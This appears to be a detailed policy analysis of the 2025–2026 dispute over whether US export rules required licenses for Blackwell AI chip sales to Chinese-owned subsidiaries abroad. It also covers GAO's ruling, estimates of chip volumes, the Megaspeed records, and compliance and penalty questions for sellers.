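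BIS denied that anything had changed. On the day of the notice, a spokesperson told Freifeld and Potkin that BIS had clarified license requirements "that have been in place since 2023" and would keep enforcing export controls rigorously. But the two reporters wrote that the department had "moved to close a potential loophole". Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who works on technology and national security, also thought BIS had closed a real gap. He added that the notice did not address the other gap described in the paper, which concerns chips made to order at foundries.

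An Nvidia official told the same reporters that the guidance changed nothing for the company. The Commerce Department had already sent Nvidia a letter requiring a license, so it could not have shipped the chips to these customers anyway. AMD did not immediately comment. A few days later, an Nvidia spokesperson told Hawkins that the loophole was a "social media story" and that the company's partners had always acted as though it did not exist. But another Nvidia official, who spoke anonymously, acknowledged that the company knew of the legal argument for unlicensed sales. The official said the argument applied to the companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers, not to Nvidia's direct shipments.

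## Was it ever legal to sell these chips without a license?

An unnamed BIS official told Hawkins that the gap never existed, which would mean that any company that shipped AI chips to Chinese firms without a license before May 31, 2026 broke the law. Other administration officials and some export control specialists said privately that the license requirement took effect only when BIS published its position that day. The text of the regulations supports BIS, but BIS had done so little to explain its reading that it would struggle to justify penalties against a seller who acted in good faith.

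### Why Nvidia and AMD were in a different position

Nvidia clearly needed a license for its own sales to Chinese companies, because the Commerce Department had written to tell it so. In an "is-informed" letter, BIS tells one company that it needs a license for named products or customers. The letter binds that company without any change to the published regulations, and BIS can issue one quickly. S&P Global quotes Kessler, in a different context, as saying that such letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process that BIS uses for licenses.

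Nvidia described one of these letters to investors in April 2025, a month before BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The letter required a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. It applied to sales to China and other D:5 countries, and to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there. Blackwell data-center chips are roughly twice as fast as the H20 on both measures, so the letter would cover them too. The Nvidia official may have had this letter in mind on May 31.

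The letters were separate from the AI Diffusion Rule, so the non-enforcement policy did not affect them. Under any reading of the policy, Nvidia would have needed a license to sell Blackwell servers directly to Alibaba in Malaysia in late 2025. A similar but separate control applied to AMD. In Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*, an Nvidia spokesperson said the guidance showed that the company's sales and vetting process was correct, since it already treated licenses as necessary for companies headquartered in China.

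But an is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it. Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer buys Blackwell chips from Nvidia, builds them into servers and sells the servers to Alibaba in Malaysia. Nvidia has sold to a Taiwanese company, though it could still be at risk if it knew where the servers were going, depending on the wording of its letter. The manufacturer has no letter, so it has to work out from the general regulations whether it needs a license. The dispute is about sellers like this manufacturer.

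Nvidia says these companies never used the supposed gap, and its spokesperson told Hawkins that it was "not a live issue for our ecosystem". Hawkins reports that some firms kept applying for licenses to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, which gives the claim some support. But Nvidia has an obvious interest in the answer, and it cannot see every dealer's resales. McGuire, the former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had very likely been buying the chips in large numbers. Either way, what Nvidia's partners did doesn't settle what the law required of them.

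### The case that sellers always needed a license

BIS's best evidence is that the worldwide license requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) stayed in the regulations throughout the disputed year, even if it was not being enforced. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only started rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished.

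BIS also cited the paragraph in an April 9, 2026, document on the rules for contract chipmakers, less than two months before the guidance. This shows that BIS still treated the paragraph as part of the current regulations. But the citation is weak evidence about enforcement, because it appears in a background passage about a January 2025 rule.

BIS can also argue that exporters should have understood the limits of its policy from the tone of the May 2025 announcement and from its stated plans. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog post, quotes an entry in the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda in which BIS said it intended to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule's changes, so it was not planning to discard everything. But the entry did not list those portions, and the parts BIS meant to keep need not have had anything to do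 with the headquarters rule. When BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, Morrison Foerster notes, it kept a license exception for chip manufacturing.

BIS can also point out that exporters never took the announcement literally, since they kept treating direct sales to China as controlled. They had therefore accepted one exception that BIS had not stated, and BIS can argue that Chinese-owned buyers in Malaysia were an equally obvious one. The two cases differ somewhat, because the controls on China were common knowledge, while BIS, as Hawkins writes, said nothing about whether its controls applied to any customers outside the countries on the 2023 list.

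### The case that BIS could not enforce the requirement

Some officials even said that the law did not require a license before May 31, which is hard to reconcile with a paragraph that was in the regulations all along. A more defensible version of their view is that the paragraph was in force, but BIS could not fairly punish anyone for ignoring it after telling the public that it would not enforce it.

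The announcement's wording supports this argument because Kessler's instruction covered the whole AI Diffusion Rule and named no exception. BIS later replied that the requirement predated the rule. The policy of requiring licenses for sales to Chinese-owned companies did, but the provision BIS relied on in May 2026 dates from January 2025, and the 2023 provision no longer covered these chips.

Lawyers at Baker McKenzie agreed with BIS about the outcome but explained it differently. They wrote after the guidance that non-enforcement had "effectively meant a return" to the 2023 control on buyers. BIS said instead that it was enforcing the new paragraph against one class of buyers. The difference matters because only the 2023 control depended on what the seller knew. If BIS and specialist lawyers disagreed about which provision applied, an exporter could reasonably have doubted whether any did.

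American courts handle this situation under the fair notice doctrine. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of its own regulation but threw out the agency's fine because the company could not have worked out that interpretation in advance. In a case against a server maker, a court could likewise agree with BIS about the law but throw out the penalty.

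The server maker would have plenty of evidence that others were confused. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says exporters were unsure whether BIS had also suspended the older control on Chinese-owned buyers. Greenberg Traurig thinks industry-wide confusion may have led to inadvertent violations. Lawyers had no settled name for what BIS had done in May 2025. Miller & Chevalier (2026) call it an "informal rescission", a vague term that could support many readings.

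BIS had a year to clear this up and could have done so with one sentence on its website, as it did on May 31. According to Hawkins, it also twice drafted rules that would have made the question irrelevant. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that Commerce withdrew one draft from interagency review on March 13, 2026.

A fair notice defense would do little for a company whose own lawyers had advised it to apply for a license, or for one that had invented a Malaysian customer to hide a Chinese buyer. Those companies also have the most to fear from prosecutors, because a criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act requires proof that the violation was willful. Prosecutors would have a weak criminal case against an exporter that read the announcement, took legal advice and sold openly to a Chinese subsidiary.

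### What the GAO decision means for past sales

GAO's decision of May 12, 2026, partly supports both sides, although GAO did not consider Chinese-owned buyers separately. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked in November 2025 whether the May 2025 announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress 60 days to reject a new rule through special procedures.

Commerce replied that it had merely told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO accepted a small part of this argument in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The planned rescission was not yet a final action, so Commerce did not have to report it to Congress. But the instruction not to enforce the rule was final, and GAO then had to decide whether it had changed companies' rights and obligations or only the department's internal procedures.

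GAO compared the chip policy with two earlier cases. In the first, the Department of Education had given student borrowers a year in which it would not treat them as being in default. GAO had found that the borrowers' obligations had not changed, because payments remained due and interest continued to build up. In the second, the credit union regulator had stopped requiring some credit unions to report their income from overdraft fees, and GAO had found that this changed their obligations. GAO concluded that the chip policy was more like the second case, because Commerce was acting as though it had already repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce had also weakened its own case by predicting a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

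So the announcement was a rule, and BIS should have sent it to Congress. GAO also said that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". This supports BIS's claim that sellers needed a license for Chinese subsidiaries throughout the year. But the same reasoning applies to every other foreign buyer of these chips, including ones that BIS did not want to control. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the AI Diffusion Rule, but Baker McKenzie called BIS's failure to notify Congress a "procedural irregularity" that made no difference to companies already following the pre-2025 rules.

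GAO's decision makes it harder for BIS to argue that sellers had fair notice. GAO had Commerce's legal views and still described a "blanket" policy that covered everyone subject to the AI Diffusion Rule. Its account of Commerce's arguments does not mention an exception for Chinese-owned buyers. Nineteen days later, BIS announced that there had been one from the start. GAO's lawyers read the policy this way even after writing to the department about it, so BIS can hardly blame a server maker for reading it the same way.

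GAO did not rule on any particular sale, and it has no power to penalize exporters. Pillsbury notes that companies could argue they relied on the BIS announcement, but that the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. The government could therefore bring a case over a June 2025 sale until June 2030, well into the next presidential term, and a future administration might be less forgiving.

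### The alleged advisory opinion

The "floodgates" paper claimed that BIS gave a company a "written advisory opinion" in spring 2026, confirming that the company needed no license to ship advanced AI chips to Chinese customers in most countries. If true, this would badly damage BIS's position. The paper offered no evidence, and the BIS official told Hawkins that the claim was false. Hawkins then asked whether BIS had confirmed the gap in any other written communication, and the official said that the bureau was reviewing its records.

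That answer doesn't rule out that someone at BIS put the same view in an email or a less formal letter. No such document appears to have become public by early December 2026, and BIS does not seem to have reported what its review found.

If the opinion is real, BIS shared the critics' reading of its policy only weeks before denying that the reading was ever correct. The company that received the opinion would have a very good defense for any sales it made on that advice. Other sellers could not claim to have relied on a letter they had never seen, but they could use it to show that the policy was ambiguous. The fair-notice argument does not depend on the letter, because the announcement and the deletion from § 744.23 are public.

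### Investigations and the November 2026 rule

In early June 2026, Hawkins reported that Trump officials were looking into whether companies had used the confusion to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese firms in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. It was unclear then whether any such sales had taken place. Warren has demanded documents, but BIS does not appear to have announced an enforcement case over such a sale.

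The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, called for a congressional investigation in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). The brief also urged Commerce to start cutting off Chinese firms' access to the chips they had bought. It is inconsistent about whether the sales were legal. It describes a "loophole" that arose because Commerce had left the status of the license requirement unclear, but also calls the chips "unlawfully procured".

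FDD takes the guidance as an admission that the sales had been legal, partly because BIS let data centers keep using chips they already had. But that allowance fits BIS's own account, that the sales required a license, at least as well. Baker McKenzie reads it as relief from General Prohibition 10, the EAR's ban on dealing in unlawfully exported goods. The data centers would not have needed that relief if the sales had been legal. BIS offered nothing similar to the companies that sold the chips.

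BIS has good reasons to be careful about bringing a case. It would have to defend its reading of the May 2025 announcement, and the company would presumably ask for any letters or emails in which BIS had discussed the question. BIS would have a much easier case against a seller that had lied about its customer than against one that had made an honest mistake.

In the November 2026 rule, BIS restated its position on direct sales. "At present, a license is required", BIS wrote in the preamble, for advanced chips that are for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. It called its new restriction on renting chips a "logical extension" of that control. In its press release, BIS likewise referred to "existing controls on the physical shipment" of American technology. These statements describe the law in November 2026, when the May guidance had already removed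 most of the doubt. They do not show what an exporter should have understood in December 2025. (Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's other claims about the past "contestable", but those concern data centers that rented chips to Chinese companies.)

BIS also wrote in the preamble that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Yet the paragraph that BIS says it was enforcing against Chinese-owned buyers all along came from that rule. BIS can reconcile the two statements only by treating the requirement as one that dates from 2023 and was carried over into a paragraph written in 2025. A company accused of making an unlicensed sale in the disputed year would be sure to quote the preamble's statement in its defense.

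## How many chips did Chinese companies' overseas units buy?

No one has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese companies' overseas units bought without a license between May 13, 2025, and May 31, 2026. The only public figure is one anonymous source's estimate of hundreds of thousands. The true number could be much lower, even zero. Better-documented figures on Chinese companies and Nvidia chips came out during 2026, but they measure other things.

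### Four routes to Nvidia chips

During that year, a Chinese company had four ways to use advanced American chips. Its unit in a country like Malaysia could buy servers and run them there, the route the May 2026 guidance addressed. The company could also rent computing power from a foreign company that owned the chips, buy the chip models that Washington allowed into China, or buy smuggled chips. Press reports often conflate these routes, partly because the numbers are similar.

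Some of the best-known clusters are rented. For example, Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* reports about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, but despite the headline, the Singapore firm Aolani Cloud buys and operates them.

Authorized sales into China did not depend on the supposed gap. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US restricted that chip in April 2025. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese orders by early March 2026, when it paused to wait for Beijing's approval.

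The most detailed estimate covers smuggling. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's AI computing power, estimates that about 466,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. The institute combined two calculations. One starts with court cases and press investigations of chips that left legitimate supply chains, then scales up the count to allow for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each might sell. Both count only chips that physically enter China, so neither includes a server that stays in a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia.

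Other findings from late 2026 concern smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million in total. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes loan filings that list Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center.

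The same chip can take more than one route. If a Chinese subsidiary bought a server in Malaysia and then sent it to Shanghai, the server would count toward the totals for both subsidiary purchases and smuggling.

### The direct evidence

The estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips appeared in the Reuters story of May 31. Freifeld and Potkin describe their source as someone in the chip industry with "deep supply-chain knowledge". They do not give the source's method or say whether the estimate excludes chips that foreign cloud companies bought to rent to Chinese customers. Excluding those chips would make a large difference to the estimate. A supplier may know that a shipment to Malaysia will serve ByteDance without knowing which company will own the servers.

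On the day of the notice, McGuire wrote on social media that Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale", without giving a number. McGuire knows the controls well but seems to have inferred this from what the rules appeared to allow. Five days later, Hawkins, whose sources included people familiar with the administration's discussions, reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had happened.

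The applications for licenses to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia are better evidence, though of something narrower. They show that there was demand for such shipments and that some sellers did not feel free to make them without permission. Neither the number of chips in the applications nor BIS's response is public. A seller who thought no license was necessary would not have applied, so BIS's files would not include the sales in dispute.

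### What the Megaspeed records add

The strongest evidence to emerge since June is about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that acquired Nvidia hardware for data centers in Southeast Asia. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters story of December 1, describes 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth US$13.3 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Some of the largest involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

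Both entries amended an existing agreement to supply computing power. Apex, a Chinese company's overseas unit, was paying billions to use machines with advanced chips in someone else's data centers, so the figures are for rentals, not chip purchases. The documents do not identify the final users or show any hardware reaching China.

Both entries average about $3.45 million per system, which is much closer to the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips than to that of a server with eight. If the systems were racks, the 440 contained about 31,700 chips and the 615 about 44,300. The total would be about 76,000 chips, or fewer if the two amendments overlap.

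Megaspeed was the buyer, even if Alibaba financed its chip purchases through Apex. Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have done so. The arrangement resembles a purchase in that Apex seems to have put down close to the full price of the hardware. Apex also had a claim on equipment. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found corporate records showing that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024. Apex could claim it if the subsidiary failed to meet its obligations, much as a bank can claim a mortgaged house it doesn't own. The pledge was still active in November 2026.

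BIS put Apex and several Megaspeed companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, because of the risk that they would divert chips to unauthorized users. Alibaba says Apex never diverted any. BIS's decision does not give the number of chips Apex bought for itself.

We can't work out how many chips Megaspeed handled from the $13.3 billion total, because it includes equipment orders, customer deposits, data-center agreements and loans. The same servers could be counted twice, once when Megaspeed ordered them and again when a customer paid a deposit. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) similarly warns against adding the roughly $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment that Megaspeed acquired to the roughly $4.2 billion that Apex prepaid to Megaspeed and other companies. The sum would mix purchases of hardware with payments for a service.

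The records also give some reason to doubt that subsidiaries bought very large numbers of chips. Well before May 2025, Alibaba had an arrangement to use Nvidia chips abroad without owning them. Buying the same machines through a doubtful gap in the rules would have added legal risk. Some Chinese companies may still have preferred ownership for advantages such as lower costs over several years and no dependence on another company's finances.

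Megaspeed also bought servers from Aivres, a California manufacturer. OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organization's incident monitor, describes Aivres as the renamed US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023. Aivres bought large quantities of Nvidia chips, but its purchases inside the United States were not exports, so they do not belong in the count either.

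### A check against prices

The Megaspeed figures allow a rough test of the Reuters source's estimate. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. That averages about $34,000 per processor, with some older models included. The Blackwell order from Apex comes to about $48,000 per chip if each system is a 72-chip rack. At those prices, 200,000 chips, the minimum for "hundreds of thousands", would have cost roughly $7 billion to $10 billion.

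C4ADS notes that reporters have identified Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Chinese subsidiaries would have had to buy 1.5 to 2 times as much hardware in about a year as Megaspeed imported in nearly three. China's largest internet companies could afford that. But so much has come out about Megaspeed that it would be surprising if purchases on that scale had left no invoice, asset register or shipping record that a reporter could find.

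The region's chip trade is large enough. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in January through April 2025, already 32 percent more than in all of 2024. But this surge came before BIS announced its non-enforcement policy, so high imports into Malaysia are not by themselves evidence that anyone was using the gap. Some buyers may have been stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date of May 15.

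### What Epoch AI's data can show

Epoch AI has one dataset that estimates who owns the world's AI chips and another that estimates which countries the chips are in. Neither bounds the number of chips that Chinese companies' overseas units bought, because neither identifies chips that are Chinese-owned but located outside China, such as those a Chinese subsidiary bought for a data center in Malaysia.

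Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The institute estimates how many chips each designer sold from earnings reports, analysts' research and press coverage, then divides the chips among the largest owners. The figure excludes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also excludes smuggled chips, for which the institute added a separate estimate on April 30, 2026.

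Epoch AI's FAQ defines the "China" category as mainland Chinese purchases through official channels. The category covers Huawei's chips, plus Nvidia and AMD chips that the US had either approved for export or not yet restricted. Blackwell servers that a Chinese company's Singapore unit bought from a Taiwanese manufacturer would not fit that definition. The underlying sales data also do not track such servers, because Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the supposed gap concerned what the assembler did next. These servers would most likely fall under "Other", with smaller cloud providers, government-backed projects and many ordinary companies.

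The data are too rough to reveal an unexplained surplus in "Other", which might hint at hidden purchases. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted the chips of Oracle, a large US cloud company, according to its changelog. The mistake had inflated "Other" by the computing power of around 1 million Nvidia H100s, which exceeds that of 300,000 Blackwell chips.

The second dataset, which the institute introduced in October 2026, combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. It shows that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs records show where a server arrived but not where its owner's parent company is based, so a server for a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would count as Malaysian.

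Subtracting one dataset from the other does not help estimate Chinese companies' overseas holdings. If those holdings were large, Chinese companies' share of the world's chips by ownership should exceed China's share by location, but the published figures are 5 percent by ownership and 10 percent by location. This probably reflects differences in what the two datasets include and the periods they cover, so it does not show that overseas holdings are small.

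### Two estimates of China's total compute

Two ChinaTalk articles published before the guidance tried to estimate all the computing power available to China, wherever it is and whoever owns it. Both used H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same total peak rate of dense 8-bit operations as the chips being counted.

In the first article, Aqib Zakaria estimated that China's supply of computing power was about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That total consists of about 460,000 H100e of legally imported chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips, 904,000 of chips made in China, and 1,026,000 of computing power that Chinese users could reach remotely. Zakaria estimated smuggling and remote access with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results.

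This estimate has no separate category for chips that Chinese subsidiaries own abroad. Some are probably in the remote-access total, because Zakaria included dedicated clusters that Chinese entities had built in other countries, as well as capacity at foreign cloud companies. Zakaria then applied a multiplier to allow for undiscovered clusters. Adding subsidiary purchases to the 2.8 million could therefore count some chips twice.

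The remote-access total gives a very loose upper limit on purchases up to that time. If all of that capacity came from Blackwell chips that Chinese subsidiaries owned, the median would equal about 410,000 chips and the top of the range 720,000. The real number must be well below that, since foreign companies own much of this capacity. The limit is too high to rule out the Reuters source's estimate, and it does not cover the last weeks before the notice.

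The next day, ChinaTalk published a second article under the same title, in which Nick Corvino estimated demand. Corvino calculated that everyday use of AI models in China requires about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Corvino assumed that deployed chips are busy 55 percent of the time, which implies 431,000 H100e in place. Adding 128,000 for training new models gave a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino also assumed that only 20 percent of the chips China has acquired are active at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. That implies China has acquired 2.8 million H100e, or 1.9 million if 30 percent are active and 5.6 million if 10 percent are.

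Corvino and Zakaria did not share their numbers until they had finished, but their estimates may agree less closely than they appear to, because Corvino's last step seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle for part of the day or between training runs, while the 20 percent is supposed to be the share of chips that are active. Dividing only the active chips, about 271,000 H100e on Corvino's figures, by 0.20 gives less than 1.4 million. That would still be within a factor of about two of Zakaria's estimate, which is fairly good for this kind of exercise, but it would not independently confirm 2.8 million.

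### What 100,000 or 300,000 Blackwell chips would mean

How much computing power 100,000 or 300,000 Blackwell chips would add depends on the factor used to convert them to H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's standard B200 performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so one B200 equals about 2.27 H100e. The version in Nvidia's 72-chip racks performs about 5,000 trillion, or about 2.5 H100e. Zakaria used the 2.5 factor, and the chip counts in Epoch AI's smuggling report imply it too.

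| Blackwell chips | H100e at 2.27 each | H100e at 2.5 each | Size relative to 2.8 million, at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 227,000 | 250,000 | 9% |
| 300,000 | 682,000 | 750,000 | 27% |

If none of these chips were already in the 2.8 million, they would make up 8 percent of the combined total in the first case and 21 percent in the second.

The larger purchase would be a major source of computing power for China, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips. The smaller one would equal the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made for Chinese orders, since an H200 counts as one H100e. But the national estimates are too imprecise to show either purchase. The low and high ends of Zakaria's total are 3 million H100e apart. In Corvino's calculation, lowering the share of active chips from 20 percent to a little over 18 percent has the same effect as adding 100,000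 Blackwell chips.

A share of the total may also understate how much the purchases mattered to the buyers. Corvino argues that Chinese companies need their best chips for training, and estimates China's dedicated training capacity at 128,000 H100e. By that estimate, 100,000 Blackwell chips in usable clusters would provide nearly twice that capacity. Comparisons in H100e are crude, because they ignore memory and the connections between chips.

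The 2.8 million figure was also an estimate for early 2026 at the latest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. The Blackwell chips from the disputed year will therefore make up a shrinking share of what Chinese companies use.

### The records that would settle the question

Anyone counting these purchases would need to know each server's chip model, delivery date and destination, the buyer's ultimate parent, whether the buyer took ownership, and whether BIS had issued a license.

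Server makers have most of this information. The EAR require exporters to keep transaction records for five years, so invoices from 2025 should still exist. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that US investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A similar request to the largest server makers, covering all customers with Chinese parent companies, would probably answer most of the question. Nvidia says it is cooperating with congressional investigations, but no committee appears to have published a count by early December 2026.

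Company accounts could help show whether a subsidiary bought servers or rented them. A subsidiary that bought $2 billion of servers would normally list them as equipment, while one that paid rent in advance would list a prepayment. Physical inspections also help. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 processors, some 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported.

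Governments in the region may know less than the sellers do. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of who buys the chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia has asked Washington for the importers' names. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that BIS was still mapping which chips Chinese firms rented overseas. Without that information, someone who found a large cluster serving a Chinese company could not tell whether the company owned the chips or rented them.

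## What do sellers and data centers have to check?

A company that ships AI servers outside the United States has to know where its customer is and who owns it. Greenberg Traurig says exporters need to know where the end user and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. It warns them not to rely solely on the end user's location or on the headquarters of the immediate customer, which may only be a dealer.

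### Before a shipment

No official list of companies with Chinese parents exists, so a seller has to check who owns each customer. In Singapore or Malaysia, it can start with the public company register, which names a company's shareholders, and follow the chain of ownership up to a company that no other company controls. The chain often runs through places such as the Cayman Islands, where the register does not show shareholders. In that case the seller needs documents from the customer, preferably including a signed statement about the ultimate parent.

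Crowell & Moring recommend tracing ownership to the "ultimate beneficial" owners, the people who ultimately profit from the company. That goes further than the headquarters rule, which covers parent companies, not individuals, but it is a good way to find a parent hidden behind a nominee.

If the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, another D:5 country or Macau, the seller must apply for a license before shipping. BIS will probably refuse, so a seller that finds a Chinese parent usually loses the order.

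Distributors make these checks harder because a server maker that sells to a Taiwanese dealer may never meet the final customer. It has to get the dealer to identify that customer and pass on the ownership documents. In May 2025, BIS published warning signs and recommended checks for chip sellers worried about smuggling. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* adds that BIS may put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US security interests, for instance by training models for Chinese military intelligence, even if it broke no export rule. A listed data center could lose its suppliers even if it had every license it needed.

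A data center operator's checks depend on its role. An operator that buys servers is the customer and should expect questions about its own shareholders. If it later hands those servers to another company in the same country, that is an in-country transfer, and it has to check the new holder's parent as a seller would. An operator that only provides space and power for a tenant's servers exports nothing, but it can still get into trouble for housing goods that someone else exported illegally. Baker McKenzie advises operators to review their obligations whenever they take on new clients, add capacity or change their services.

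### Sales already made

Because BIS holds that the license requirement never lapsed, sellers also have reason to recheck what they shipped after May 13, 2025. Greenberg Traurig suggests reviewing recent transactions, distributor relationships and procedures for accepting new customers. A server maker would list every server with a paragraph-a chip that it shipped outside the United States, remove the licensed sales, and look up the parent company of each remaining customer.

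A seller that finds an unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary can report itself. BIS's *Voluntary self-disclosure* (2025), the section of the EAR on this procedure, invites reports from anyone who believes they "may have violated" the rules, so a company can report without conceding that it did. The company first notifies BIS's Office of Export Enforcement, then normally has 180 days to send a full account. The report earns credit only if it arrives before the government has learned the same information from another source and begun investigating. Officials have reportedly been looking into such sales since early June 2026, so a seller that waited risked losing that credit.

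When BIS sets a penalty, it counts disclosure in the company's favor and treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation as a reason for a harsher one. This puts pressure on sellers that relied in good faith on the May 2025 announcement. A seller could answer that it saw no apparent violation to disclose, but that argument is weaker if its own lawyers wrote a memo in June 2026 saying there was one.

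The maximum civil fine for each violation is twice the transaction's value or a fixed amount of more than $360,000, whichever is higher. For AI servers, twice the value is nearly always higher. BIS can also revoke a company's licenses and bar it from exporting controlled goods, which could be worse than the fine for a business that depends on Nvidia's chips. Willful violations can bring criminal penalties of up to $1 million each and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

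BIS's penalty guidelines give a starting figure for a civil fine, which officials then adjust for the facts of the case. They take the value of the transaction from invoices, customs declarations and similar papers, or from the market price if the papers don't show it. For a lease, they generally use the value of the lease. Suppose a company sold ten racks of Blackwell chips to a Chinese subsidiary for $35 million, and BIS treated the sale as a single violation:

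| | Company disclosed the sale | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | up to $17.5 million | up to $35 million |
| Egregious case | up to $35 million | up to $70 million |

These are upper limits on the starting figure, and a seller with a good fair notice argument might pay far less or nothing. Still, disclosure halves the limit in both rows.

### Does it matter what the seller knew?

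Two law firms' readings of the requirement lead to different answers. Hogan Lovells reads it as one of strict liability. Baker McKenzie describes a return to the 2023 control, which would bring back that control's "knowledge" condition. BIS describes the requirement as preexisting, which fits Baker McKenzie's account. But the text better supports Hogan Lovells' reading, because the "knowledge" condition is in § 744.23, which no longer lists these chips.

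Under the strict reading, a seller whose customer lied about its parent would break the rules by shipping a Blackwell server but not by shipping a weaker paragraph b chip, because those chips stayed in § 744.23. This odd result may be tolerable, since the stronger chips are the ones BIS worries about, but nothing in the notice suggests that BIS chose it.

The two readings differ mainly for a seller that made a proper check and was deceived. A seller that ignored obvious signs of a Chinese parent already had no defense under the 2023 control. Even on the strict reading, BIS's guidelines let officials reduce the fine for a deceived seller that was unaware of the violation and had a sound compliance program. Prosecutors also could not show that such a seller acted willfully.

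In November 2026 BIS rescinded the worldwide requirement that Hogan Lovells' argument relies on, but repeated that sales for Chinese-headquartered companies need a license. The argument therefore mainly concerns sales before November 19, 2026. The government could bring a case over one of those sales as late as 2031.

### Three buyers in Singapore

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker received three orders for Blackwell racks in June 2026, all for delivery to Singapore. (Since November 19 it would need a license for any of them, because BIS has added Singapore to the countries where nearly all buyers other than American companies need one. In a country such as Japan or Germany, the answer still depends on the headquarters rule.)

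The first buyer is a wholly owned subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou. The server maker needs a license, even if the subsidiary has its own managers, pays taxes in Singapore and will never move the racks out of that country. Placing a Cayman Islands holding company between the two would not remove the license requirement, because the rule depends on the ultimate parent company. A license application would face a presumption of denial.

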